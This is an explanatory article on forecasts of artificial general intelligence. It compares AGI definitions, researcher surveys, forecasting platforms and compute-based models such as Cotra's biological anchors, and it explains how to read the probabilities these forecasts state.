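# Timelines for artificial general intelligence and the problem of stating probabilities

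## What counts as general AI, and what a forecast of it says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most or nearly all cognitive work. Some parliamentary documents call it "general AI". Several companies say they intend to build it. A few researchers and executives say it already exists, and many others disagree about whether it will arrive within years, within decades or never. People in the field call an estimate of when it will arrive a "timeline".

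Forecasters disagree about what counts as general AI almost as much as about when it will arrive. A legislator who hears "five years" needs to know what event the speaker means and how likely they think it is within that time.

### The main definitions

METR's *AGI*, a short briefing from a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, traces one early definition of artificial general intelligence to Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud described machines that rival the human brain and could be used in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter gives a more economic definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter doesn't put a number on "most" or specify whether physical work such as plumbing counts as well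 as desk work such as tax advice.

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a label used for two quite different standards. In the large recent surveys, HLMI arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom required only that machines could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The two are easy to mix up. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute, uses a version of the harder standard in its summary and the easier one in its chapter on definitions. (According to the review, language models drafted most of its text, and the researchers checked and revised it.) The difference matters because wording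 alone can move survey answers by decades.

Some forecasters who build models of AI progress require the machine to equal or beat top human professionals, rather than typical ones, at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and adapting to new situations. A machine might overtake an average translator years before it overtakes the best one. The definitions also differ on cost. A system that reasoned as well as any physicist but cost more to run than a physicist's salary would pass this top-expert test and fail the "more cheaply" part of HLMI.

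In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues based their definition on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory from psychology, which sorts human mental abilities into broad groups. They divide general intelligence into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, and adapt the tests that psychologists give to people, with a well-educated adult as the standard. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 27% on this scale and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory among the serious gaps. OpenAI has since replaced both models, so the figures are out of date, but the method still has an advantage over a yes-or-no definition because it shows where a system is weak. The overall percentage can still hide a domain where the system can do very little.

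Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, used the term in 2016 for AI that brings a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Later forecasters often measured this as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. METR lists two other economic tests that people have proposed for AGI itself: $100 billion in profits and 10% annual growth in world output. A machine could meet every definition based on ability and still fail all of these tests if people made little use of it.

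### Capability, deployment and social change

That possibility is why Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. A capability exists when some system first has it, probably inside the company that developed it. It is deployed when it is part of widely used products or ways of working. Society begins to change when the effects show up in productivity, employment, national security or relations between states.

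Suppose a computer scientist tells a committee to expect AGI by 2030, and an economist tells it to expect no major effect on labour until 2045. The computer scientist is probably talking about a system that works in a laboratory, and the economist about wages and jobs. Both can be right if such a system takes fifteen years to have a major effect on labour.

A gap of that length would not be unusual. Productivity across US manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. As counterpoints to this comparison, Sarma and colleagues note that companies can deliver software over the internet almost at once, that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and that a sufficiently capable AI might speed up its own deployment. The ChatGPT figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it counts people who tried a product, which is a measure of deployment,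 while the electricity figure measures what factories gained after reorganising around the technology. How long the last stage will take for AI is still unknown.

The stage that matters depends on the policy. A system that can design a weapon is dangerous before anyone sells it, and it may appear well before AGI on any definition, so security measures have to be based on capabilities. Labour and education policy can wait for more of the economic evidence. In war games that RAND ran in 2024, participants' recommendations changed dramatically depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

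### Whether AGI has already arrived

By some definitions, AGI may already exist. In a *Nature* Comment published in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, already are AGI. They first reject requirements that people don't meet either. Erika Johnson explains in an article for the University of California San Diego, where the four work, that no person knows everything or masters every task, so general intelligence cannot require it. They also reject the need for a body or a human kind of mind.

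The four then arrange the evidence in three tiers. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation good enough for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in writing. Next comes expert performance, such as gold medals in academic olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which few humans achieve. They say leading models have reached the first two. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophers' news site Daily Nous, reports that they admit any exact threshold is arbitrary. In defence, they argue that people judge one another's intelligence from behaviour alone.

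Critics disputed that last step. In the discussion at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin used an old counterexample, a look-up table large enough to return the right answer to every question, which nobody would call intelligent. How a thing produces its answers is therefore relevant evidence, and considering it is not prejudice against machines. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, argues that the known way language models generate text is enough to explain what they do, with no need to infer understanding. Daniel Story, also at Daily Nous, found an inconsistency in the definition. The Comment starts from nearly all the cognitive tasks that humans can do, but later excludes those that involve a body.

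Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, say that the Comment lowers the standard for AGI. The term originally meant flexible and reliable competence in unfamiliar conditions, they argue, and high marks on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems) do not establish it, since companies can train their models for the test. They also say that current systems lack lasting goals, have difficulty with long chains of work, and depend on people to set the task and check the result. Better models could overcome these shortcomings, but they could not answer the objection about how the answers come about, because it does not concern performance. For many purposes a parliament can set that objection aside, since a system that does an accountant's work affects accountants whether or not it understands anything.

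The argument resumed when OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the briefing, as quoted in Siegler (2026), *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it had under OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the launch materials make no formal claim. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips were used to train the model, announced that AGI had arrived. According to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*, Gary Marcus replied that Huang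 had offered neither a definition nor enough evidence, and that Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria he and Miles Brundage had drawn up.

Much of the dispute concerned a single test, ARC-AGI-3, which gives a system unfamiliar game-like puzzles without instructions. Humans can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% in a set-up that also preserved its internal reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its organisers do not treat the near-perfect score as proof of AGI because, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports, the puzzles are closed and predictable in ways that the world is not.

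OpenAI's charter sets a different test, outperforming people at most paid work, and the evidence that Astra meets it is weaker. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating whole workflows. These scores aren't enough to tell whether Astra outperforms people, because that also depends on how people would do on the same tasks and on how well the tasks represent the economy.

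### Whether a vague term is useless

Days before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Some commentators go further and conclude that the term is useless, but the philosopher Toby Ord disagrees. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, he compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain that hikers are climbing. From the valley they can sensibly plan for the cloud, and they bring ropes because they will not see far inside it. Hours later a haze forms and slowly thickens, and none of them can say exactly when they entered the cloud. Later still they are clearly above it. The concept was useful even though it had no sharp boundary, but it was more useful from a distance than in the haze.

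Ord compares AGI to a cloud that is "already getting a bit misty". He would set the bar for AGI somewhat higher than the *Nature* Comment does, but he accepts that this is debatable. For planning, he prefers a later threshold, the point at which AI dramatically changes civilisation, for example by doubling the global rate of technological progress.

The hikers eventually agree because the haze clears. The comparison fails if AI stays brilliant at some things and poor at others for a long time, a possibility that Sarma and colleagues take seriously. People could then disagree for years about whether AGI had arrived. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), a mathematical paper, presents a framework in which a timeline has no formal meaning unless it specifies the distribution of tasks on which the system must perform, since success on one range of tasks does not carry over to all others. Ord would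 probably not go that far, but he too warns against comparing dates for different versions of the concept.

### How to read a forecast

Even after defining the event, a forecaster needs more than one number to describe when it might happen. Ord's essay reproduces an early 2026 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is prominent among those who expect AGI soon. The event he forecasts is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so the forecast is about capability rather than social change.

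Kokotajlo considers 2028 the most likely single year for general AI to arrive, which makes it the mode of his forecast. But he puts the chance of arrival by then at only 27%, so he also thinks it probably won't arrive by 2028. His median, the year by which he thinks arrival is as likely as not, is 2030. The median is later than the mode because the forecast has a long tail, in which many distant years each get a little probability. His 80% interval runs from 2027, when the chance of arrival reaches 10%, to some year after 2050, when it reaches 90%.

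These percentages are credences, or degrees of belief. Forecasters can't estimate them from past arrivals of AGI, as an insurer estimates the risk of a house fire from past fires. Kokotajlo's credence of 27% means that he is about as confident that AGI will arrive by 2028 as he would be of drawing a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, 27 of them red.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. Forethought also divides Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential terms, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. If the current term ends in January 2029 and the event has not happened, the first 28% drops out and the remaining 72% has to be scaled up to 100%. The chance for the next term becomes 35 divided by 72, or about 49%, and the median moves from 2030 to early 2033. Kokotajlo would not have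 changed his mind about the technology. A forecaster whose date slips as the years pass may therefore be consistent, although someone who refused to admit a mistake would look much the same from outside.

A forecast can also depend on conditions that readers don't notice. Sarma and colleagues say their analysis largely assumes that current trends in investment and progress will continue, which they acknowledge is not certain. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 50% chance by 2035 if investment keeps growing and 10% if it collapses, and think continued growth 60% likely. The overall chance is then 0.6 × 50% plus 0.4 × 10%, or 34%. A witness could quote either the 50% or the 34%, so a committee would need to ask whether the figure assumes continued growth.

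## Surveys of experts and public forecasting platforms

The longest-running survey of AI researchers is by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has run it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. In the main question, respondents say when they expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), assuming that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Someone who thinks a war could halt research for twenty years has to leave that possibility out of the answer.

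### The AI Impacts surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which is the largest. The team invited researchers who had published in the previous year at six leading AI conferences and journals. About 15% took part, or 2,778 people, and 1,714 of them answered the HLMI question. This question used the harder definition of HLMI, under which machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The team told respondents to ignore any advantage that comes from simply being human, as with jury service. The question ended with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so the answers are dates for capability, not deployment.

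Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, then averaged the curves. The average reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. Because a gamma curve always approaches 100% eventually, the result cannot reflect a respondent's belief that there is a real chance machines will never achieve general intelligence.

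AI Impacts published the fourth round in September 2026, nearly two years after collecting the answers. The round had 1,580 respondents (AI Impacts, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). The Hungarian business site Portfolio gives the dates and the method in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026): the researchers sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies (about 10%), and then removed people they had invited by mistake. The 50% year for HLMI was now 2042.

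The surveys also include a question about the full automation of labour, for which respondents give far later dates. For the 2016 survey, the date in the table below is 2016 plus the 122 years that *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 (first reported as 2059) | 2164 |
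| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Some accounts give the next change in the forecast as twelve years and others as thirteen, because there are two figures for 2022. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported 2059, but Grace's team later changed its code and cleaned the data again, which moved the result by a year.

A change in the forecast date is also easy to confuse with a change in the wait until that date, which shrinks as time passes. Portfolio reports that the wait for HLMI fell by 27 years between the first survey and the fourth, from 45 years to 18. Eight of those 27 years passed between the surveys, so the forecast date moved only 19 years earlier, and nearly all of that movement came after 2022.

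The largest move, thirteen years, came between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4. The same surveys also asked about 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, and the dates for those moved only one year earlier on average, with researchers bringing 21 forward and pushing 11 back. One explanation is that researchers already expected most of the tasks within ten years, which left little room for a large change. Another is that answers about all human work at once reflect the mood of the field more than answers about laundry do. The year by which researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance also moved little, from 2029 to 2027.

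These comparisons are possible only because the surveys used nearly identical wording. Other researchers ran a follow-up in 2019, but they changed the definition of HLMI and reworded many questions. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that much of the 2019 data is therefore not directly comparable.

### Two ways of asking for a date

Survey questions about when HLMI will arrive can take two forms. In the fixed-probability form, respondents give the years by which the chance of HLMI will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-year form, they give the chance that HLMI will arrive within 10, 20 and 50 years. Both sets of answers are points on a curve of probability over time, and a respondent with a settled view should produce the same curve in either form.

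Grace and colleagues randomly assigned half of their respondents to name years for given probabilities and the other half to name probabilities for given years. The first group's forecast reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040, and the second group's after 34 years, in 2057. The published date of 2047 gives the two groups equal weight, and the researchers say they do not know which form of the question is more accurate. Using only one form would have made the published date seven years earlier or ten years later.

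The effect is at least as large as the thirteen-year move, but it does not account for that move. The 2022 survey also used both forms, and its combined estimate was a wait of 37 years. Even the half of the 2023 respondents with the longer estimate expected a shorter wait than that.

Other changes in wording can matter much more. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the risk that AI poses to humanity's survival. Answers to different versions of the question differed by a factor of almost a million, and graduates who were given the odds of some other unlikely events as examples gave much lower figures. The effect on timelines is probably much smaller, because AI researchers are more used to numbers than most graduates and a date is perhaps easier to think about than a tiny risk.

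### Tasks and occupations

The gap between the last two columns of the table is harder to explain. Full automation of labour arrives when machines could do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see why any occupation would take decades longer to become automatable. Yet the gap was 69 years in 2023 and still 56 years in the fourth survey.

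Different people answered the two questions, so the gap between the answers does not mean that any one respondent was inconsistent. But Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views. The researchers say they do not know what caused the gap, and they suggest several possible causes.

Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues undisturbed, so some respondents to the question on full automation of labour may have allowed for wars or collapses. They may also have counted physical work in "occupations" but not in "tasks", or imagined machines actually replacing workers, although the question is only about what is feasible. The summary of the RAND review by Sarma and colleagues contains this last error, describing full automation of labour as requiring "economic deployment", which the survey's wording rules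 out.

The order of the questions may also affect the answers. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. The most popular category was computing and mathematics, roughly their own field. Someone who has just thought of the job that is hardest to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has been thinking about machines in general.

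*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports an older survey, conducted at three AI conferences in 2018, that asked about shares of the work that humans are paid to do. The median respondent gave even odds that AI could automate 90% of it in 25 years and 99% in 50 years. On those answers, going from 90% to 99% would take as long as reaching 90%. A forecast for "every task" or "all occupations" therefore depends mostly on the last tasks to be automated, and people may have very different tasks in mind.

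AI Impacts leads with the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and Grace admitted in 2022 that leaving the question about full automation of labor out of the headline biased it towards earlier dates. Two witnesses can correctly cite the same survey and give different dates, 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labor. Neither date better represents what researchers "really" think.

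Another answer also suggests that respondents had not thought through the definition of HLMI. In 2023 they gave a median chance of only 10% that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions two years after HLMI. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls this absurd, arguing that a machine that does everything better than a person, and is built on entirely different lines, would already be far ahead on the first day. The estimate fits badly with a definition that already requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people, though it does not formally contradict it, since being better does not entail being vastly better.

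### Who answers

The response rate was 21% in 2016, 15% in 2023 and 10% in the fourth round. Grace and colleagues point out that about 10% is normal for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people, so these rates are not unusual. The sample could still be skewed if people who find the subject exciting or frightening are more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about it.

Earlier surveys show how much the choice of sample can affect forecasts. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who used the less demanding of the two definitions of HLMI, had 170 respondents. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that only 29 were among the hundred most cited authors in AI, while 72 came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, whose attendees are more likely to think AGI is coming. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that the conference respondents attended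 made a statistically significant difference to every forecast. Those at a meeting on human-level AI gave the earliest dates and were the most confident in them.

AI Impacts avoids this problem by inviting authors from large general conferences. Adding four more conferences and journals in 2023 did not notably change the answers, but respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI eleven years earlier than the rest. The fourth survey probably also has too few people from the companies building the most advanced systems, because, as Portfolio explains, those companies now publish less in the places where AI Impacts finds its respondents. People at these companies see new models first, but they also work for firms that gain from the belief that AGI is near, so including more of them would not necessarily improve the forecast.

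A newer poll gives much earlier dates but is less reliable. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 authors of AI papers online in early October 2026. Of these, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. In total, about two-thirds believed that AGI already exists or will within five years. Only 3.9% said it could never be built.

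The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is an easier standard to meet than HLMI. Respondents chose a period from a list and gave no probabilities. Of these respondents, 52.4% said that AGI still needs a fundamental breakthrough, the timing of which is hard to predict. A sample of a hundred volunteers cannot show that the field's forecasts have moved by a decade since the last AI Impacts survey, but the poll gives some reason to think that answers from December 2024 are out of date.

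Even a perfectly representative sample of AI researchers could give poor forecasts, because knowing about AI does not imply skill at forecasting. Grace and colleagues say that their respondents have no unusual forecasting skill and that experts in other subjects have often forecast badly. They also note that averages of many poor guesses are sometimes quite accurate. Averaging helps when the errors fall in different directions, but it does not remove an error that whole groups share, such as a 17-year shift caused by changing the form of the question.

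### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute tries to address the gap in forecasting skill by putting the same questions to experts and to superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The experts, who form its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, are AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers. Members of the public also answer the questions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a round held between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

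In this survey, AGI means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote in the same article gives a harder standard, which is to beat the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work. Panellists first gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they expected the panel to reach this agreement, if it does.

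The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI had arrived, and a median year of 2050, assuming the panel does agree by then. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Quoting 2050 without the 80% makes the chance sound like 50%.

Under the same assumption, the experts also gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of about 20% and 60%. The overall chance passes 50% between 2050 and 2065, at around 2057 if it rises in a straight line. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047, so their overall chance by 2047 is about 40% as well.

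These products are approximate, because the median of one question multiplied by the median of another is not generally the median of the combined answers. For example, three panellists might give chances of 60%, 80% and 100% that AGI will arrive before 2100 and, assuming it does, chances of 50%, 20% and 90% respectively that it will arrive by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panellists' overall chances of arrival by 2050 are 30%, 16% and 90%, with a median of 30%. Calculating how far the panel's true figure lies from 40% requires the individual answers.

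The panellists are forecasting when a majority of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so they are also predicting one another's judgments. The arguments over GPT-6 Astra suggest that this agreement could come well after the technology, which would make the forecast dates later than if the question asked only when the technology will exist.

The institute has already misreported one prediction about its panel's opinions. In an earlier round, panellists predicted what percentage of their colleagues would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. The average answer was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a post on a discussion forum, pointed out that these are different quantities. Someone certain that exactly 23% of the panel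 will choose "rapid progress" would put the chance of a majority choosing it at zero. The institute then corrected its report, according to a comment under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question avoids this problem because respondents estimate the chance of a majority directly.

The panel has one clear advantage over AI Impacts because it surveys the same people again, while AI Impacts invites a new set of authors each time. In 2025 and again in 2026, panellists rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the same people had changed their minds, but not by much. The institute had repeated no other long-range question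 by then, so the panel has no earlier AGI date to compare with 2050.

The experts also disagree a great deal. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the spread in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Knowing which expert to trust would therefore still leave a wide range of dates.

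### Metaculus

Anyone can register on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, and enter a forecast. The site combines the entries into a community forecast, keeps it up to date, and scores each user when the answer becomes known. Unlike the results of a survey taken in December 2024, the community forecast can change the same afternoon a new model is released.

The site has two main questions on AGI, and each replaces the concept with a list of tests that a single system must pass. The weaker question requires the system to pass a Turing test and a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, score well on the mathematics section of the SAT (the US college entrance exam), and explore an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, after limited practice. The stronger question requires it to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose the machine, score highly on questions from many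 academic subjects, solve programming problems like those used in job interviews, and assemble a complicated model car from instructions.

The lists let the site settle a question without a debate about intelligence, but they also make the target much narrower than HLMI. A system could pass every test on both lists and still be unable to manage a building site or conduct a trial, and it would not have to be cheaper than a person. The model car, however, makes the stronger question partly a forecast about robotics, which the Forecasting Research Institute's definition leaves out. Because somebody has to run the tests, the official date could be later than the date on which a system could first have passed.

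Forecasts on these questions have moved further than the results of any survey. Sarma and colleagues say that they went from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, even where the criteria include robotics. That would put AGI, in this narrow sense, around 2030. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus listed August 2028 for the weaker question, with roughly 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the stronger one, with roughly 1,900. The stronger question's date is a little later than the rounded figure from Sarma and colleagues, who note that individual forecasters sometimes move their dates back.

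Public scores are meant to make forecasters careful, and they probably do for a question about next month's election, but they work less well for questions that take decades to resolve. A user who forecasts AGI in 2060 may wait more than thirty years to learn whether the forecast was good, and may stop using the site long before then, while a user who forecasts 2028 will find out much sooner. In the meantime, users get little reward for carefully revising their forecasts every few months, and no penalty for leaving an old one in place or copying the current median.

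Prediction markets, where people bet money, have a version of the same problem that is easier to calculate. Suppose a contract sold in 2026 pays $100 in 2050 if AGI has not arrived by then. A trader who is certain of winning, but who could earn 4% a year elsewhere, should pay no more than about $39 for it. Read as a probability, that price would imply a 61% chance of AGI by 2050, even though the trader is certain it will not arrive by then. A market can reduce this distortion by paying interest on the money it holds, but interest does little to correct the distortion from traders who think that AGI would make their winnings worthless or that nobody would survive to collect them.

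### Where the answers agree and where they clash

Since about 2020, the surveys and Metaculus have both moved towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues treat this as one of their main findings, and argue that its appearance across independent methods makes it stronger evidence. They are right about the direction, but the methods are less independent than their argument assumes. Survey respondents and Metaculus users read the same news and try the same chatbots, and many of them have seen each other's forecasts. If ChatGPT led people to expect AGI too soon, it would have moved all of the forecasts at once.

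The forecasts have not moved uniformly. The year by which full automation of labour was given a 50% chance went from about 2138 in the 2016 survey to 2164 in 2022 before it began to fall. The year for a 10% chance was about 2036 in the 2016 survey and 2037 in 2023.

The surveys show little agreement on dates. Once the 80% is taken into account, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts give a date of around 2057, about fifteen years later than the date of around 2042 from the last AI Impacts respondents. Their date should be earlier, because they answered more than a year later and most of their definition is, on paper, easier to meet. It leaves out physical work, allows failure on a tenth of the tasks and accepts a machine that costs five times as much as a person.

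Part of the difference may come from the need for a majority of the panel to agree, and part from the AI Impacts method, which assumes that HLMI arrives eventually. If the institute's experts had made that assumption too, their median would be 2050, still eight years later than the AI Impacts median of 2042. The rest presumably comes from who was in each group and how the questions were put. Definitions can explain some of the 25 years between Metaculus's 2032 and the institute's 2057, but they can't explain the gap between the two surveys, because the survey with the more demanding definition gave the earlier date.

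## Forecasts calculated from trends and models

Forecasters who calculate a date for AGI have to write down their reasoning, whereas survey respondents rarely explain theirs. The simplest calculation uses the distance AI still has to go on some measurable scale and its speed along that scale. The speed usually comes from data, but the distance depends on a guess because there is not yet an agreed example of AGI to measure.

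### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published the best-known early calculation, *Draft report on AI timelines*, in September 2020. She considered transformative AI in the form of a single trained model. She estimated how much compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) such a model would need with the methods of 2020, and then the year in which a developer could afford that much.

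Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and asked how much computation it took to produce one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, explains in a guide to her report that this question has no single answer. One could count the computation in a brain from birth to the age of 32, or in every nervous system since the first neurons evolved. For the second count, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode worm. She settled on six estimates, the "biological anchors", and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

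Three of the six anchors assume a neural network that does about as much computation per second as the brain. They differ in the "horizon", which is roughly how much experience the network needs before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it. The short horizon is one second to about 17 minutes, the medium horizon is about 17 minutes to 12 days, and the long horizon is about 12 days to 32 years. The genome anchor assumes a model with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.

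| Anchor | Weight | Operations needed (median) | Affordable if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year | Affordable if it grows 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 2029 | 2025 |
| Network, short horizon | 15% | 10³² | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 10% | 10³³ | 2038 | 2030 |
| Network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2041 | 2031 |
| Network, long horizon | 20% | 10³⁷ | 2045 | 2034 |
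| All of evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2052 | 2037 |

The remaining 10% of the weight covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. The dates in the last two columns come from a simplified version of Cotra's calculation, not from Cotra herself. It starts from the roughly 10²³ operations used to train GPT-3 in 2020 and assumes that effective compute (compute multiplied by gains in efficiency) grows at a constant rate. The medium-horizon network needs about 300 billion times as much as GPT-3, a level reached after 21 years at the slower rate and 11 at the faster one.

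Cotra's own projection had spending grow more slowly after 2025, doubling every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest country. She assumed that the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years and that efficiency would double every two to three. This gave a chance of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

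Her judgement entered mainly through the weights. She gave the lifetime anchor only 5%, partly because it implied that models of a size that already existed had a good chance of being transformative, and they plainly were not. She considered horizon length the largest source of uncertainty. Yet going from the short horizon to the long one, which multiplies the compute by 100,000, delays the date by only nine years at the slower growth rate, because the growth is exponential. An error in the growth rate can shift the date by as much.

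### How the median moved from 2050 to 2030

In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that Cotra's forecast went wrong on efficiency. She assumed it would improve by about 30% a year, but the real figure was nearer 200%. Her estimates of spending and chip prices were close. Overall, she expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold.

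Cotra based her estimate of efficiency mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 model had halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time because she reasoned that researchers make the fastest progress on narrow problems with clear scores. Later research found that the rate varies about tenfold between tasks and is slow on easy ones, where people have already made the obvious improvements. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

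Three revisions followed. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her own median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050. She had seen surprisingly fast progress, but had also lowered the bar for what counts as transformative and come to think that short-horizon training might be enough. Only the fast progress is simply new data. In 2023 Tom Davidson added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and the model's median moved from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch's measured growth rates into Davidson's version and got 2030.

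Alexander takes some comfort from this, since correcting one or two inputs in 2020 would have produced a forecast that still looks good. The corrected date of 2030 agrees with what many people in the field now expect, but it has not yet been tested, because AGI on most definitions has not arrived. It is also unclear whether Cotra would have published 2030 if she had used the right growth rate. A date only ten years away would have seemed extreme at the time, and she might have questioned her other inputs.

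Critics at the time had other objections. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, distrusted Cotra's anchors and expected some new method to make her calculations irrelevant. No such method has appeared so far. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the elaborate model depended on one or two inputs that Cotra had barely researched. He thought the crucial one was the falling price of chips and mentioned efficiency almost in passing, but his general point was right. Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky defended the method as the best available "best guess" but said its purpose was to bound the date, not pinpoint it. Even as a bound it did badly at the early end, since it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

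### METR's time horizon

METR gives AI systems tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it. Systems generally do well on short tasks and badly on long ones. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Because task length is measured in human time, a system with a 16-hour horizon may finish a 16-hour task in a fraction of that time.

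AI systems soon get nearly full marks on any one test, so no single test can measure both a model that can barely write a paragraph and one that can write a complex program. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how METR combined three sets of tasks, from software steps that take a person a few seconds to research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR put all the tasks on one scale based on how long they take people.

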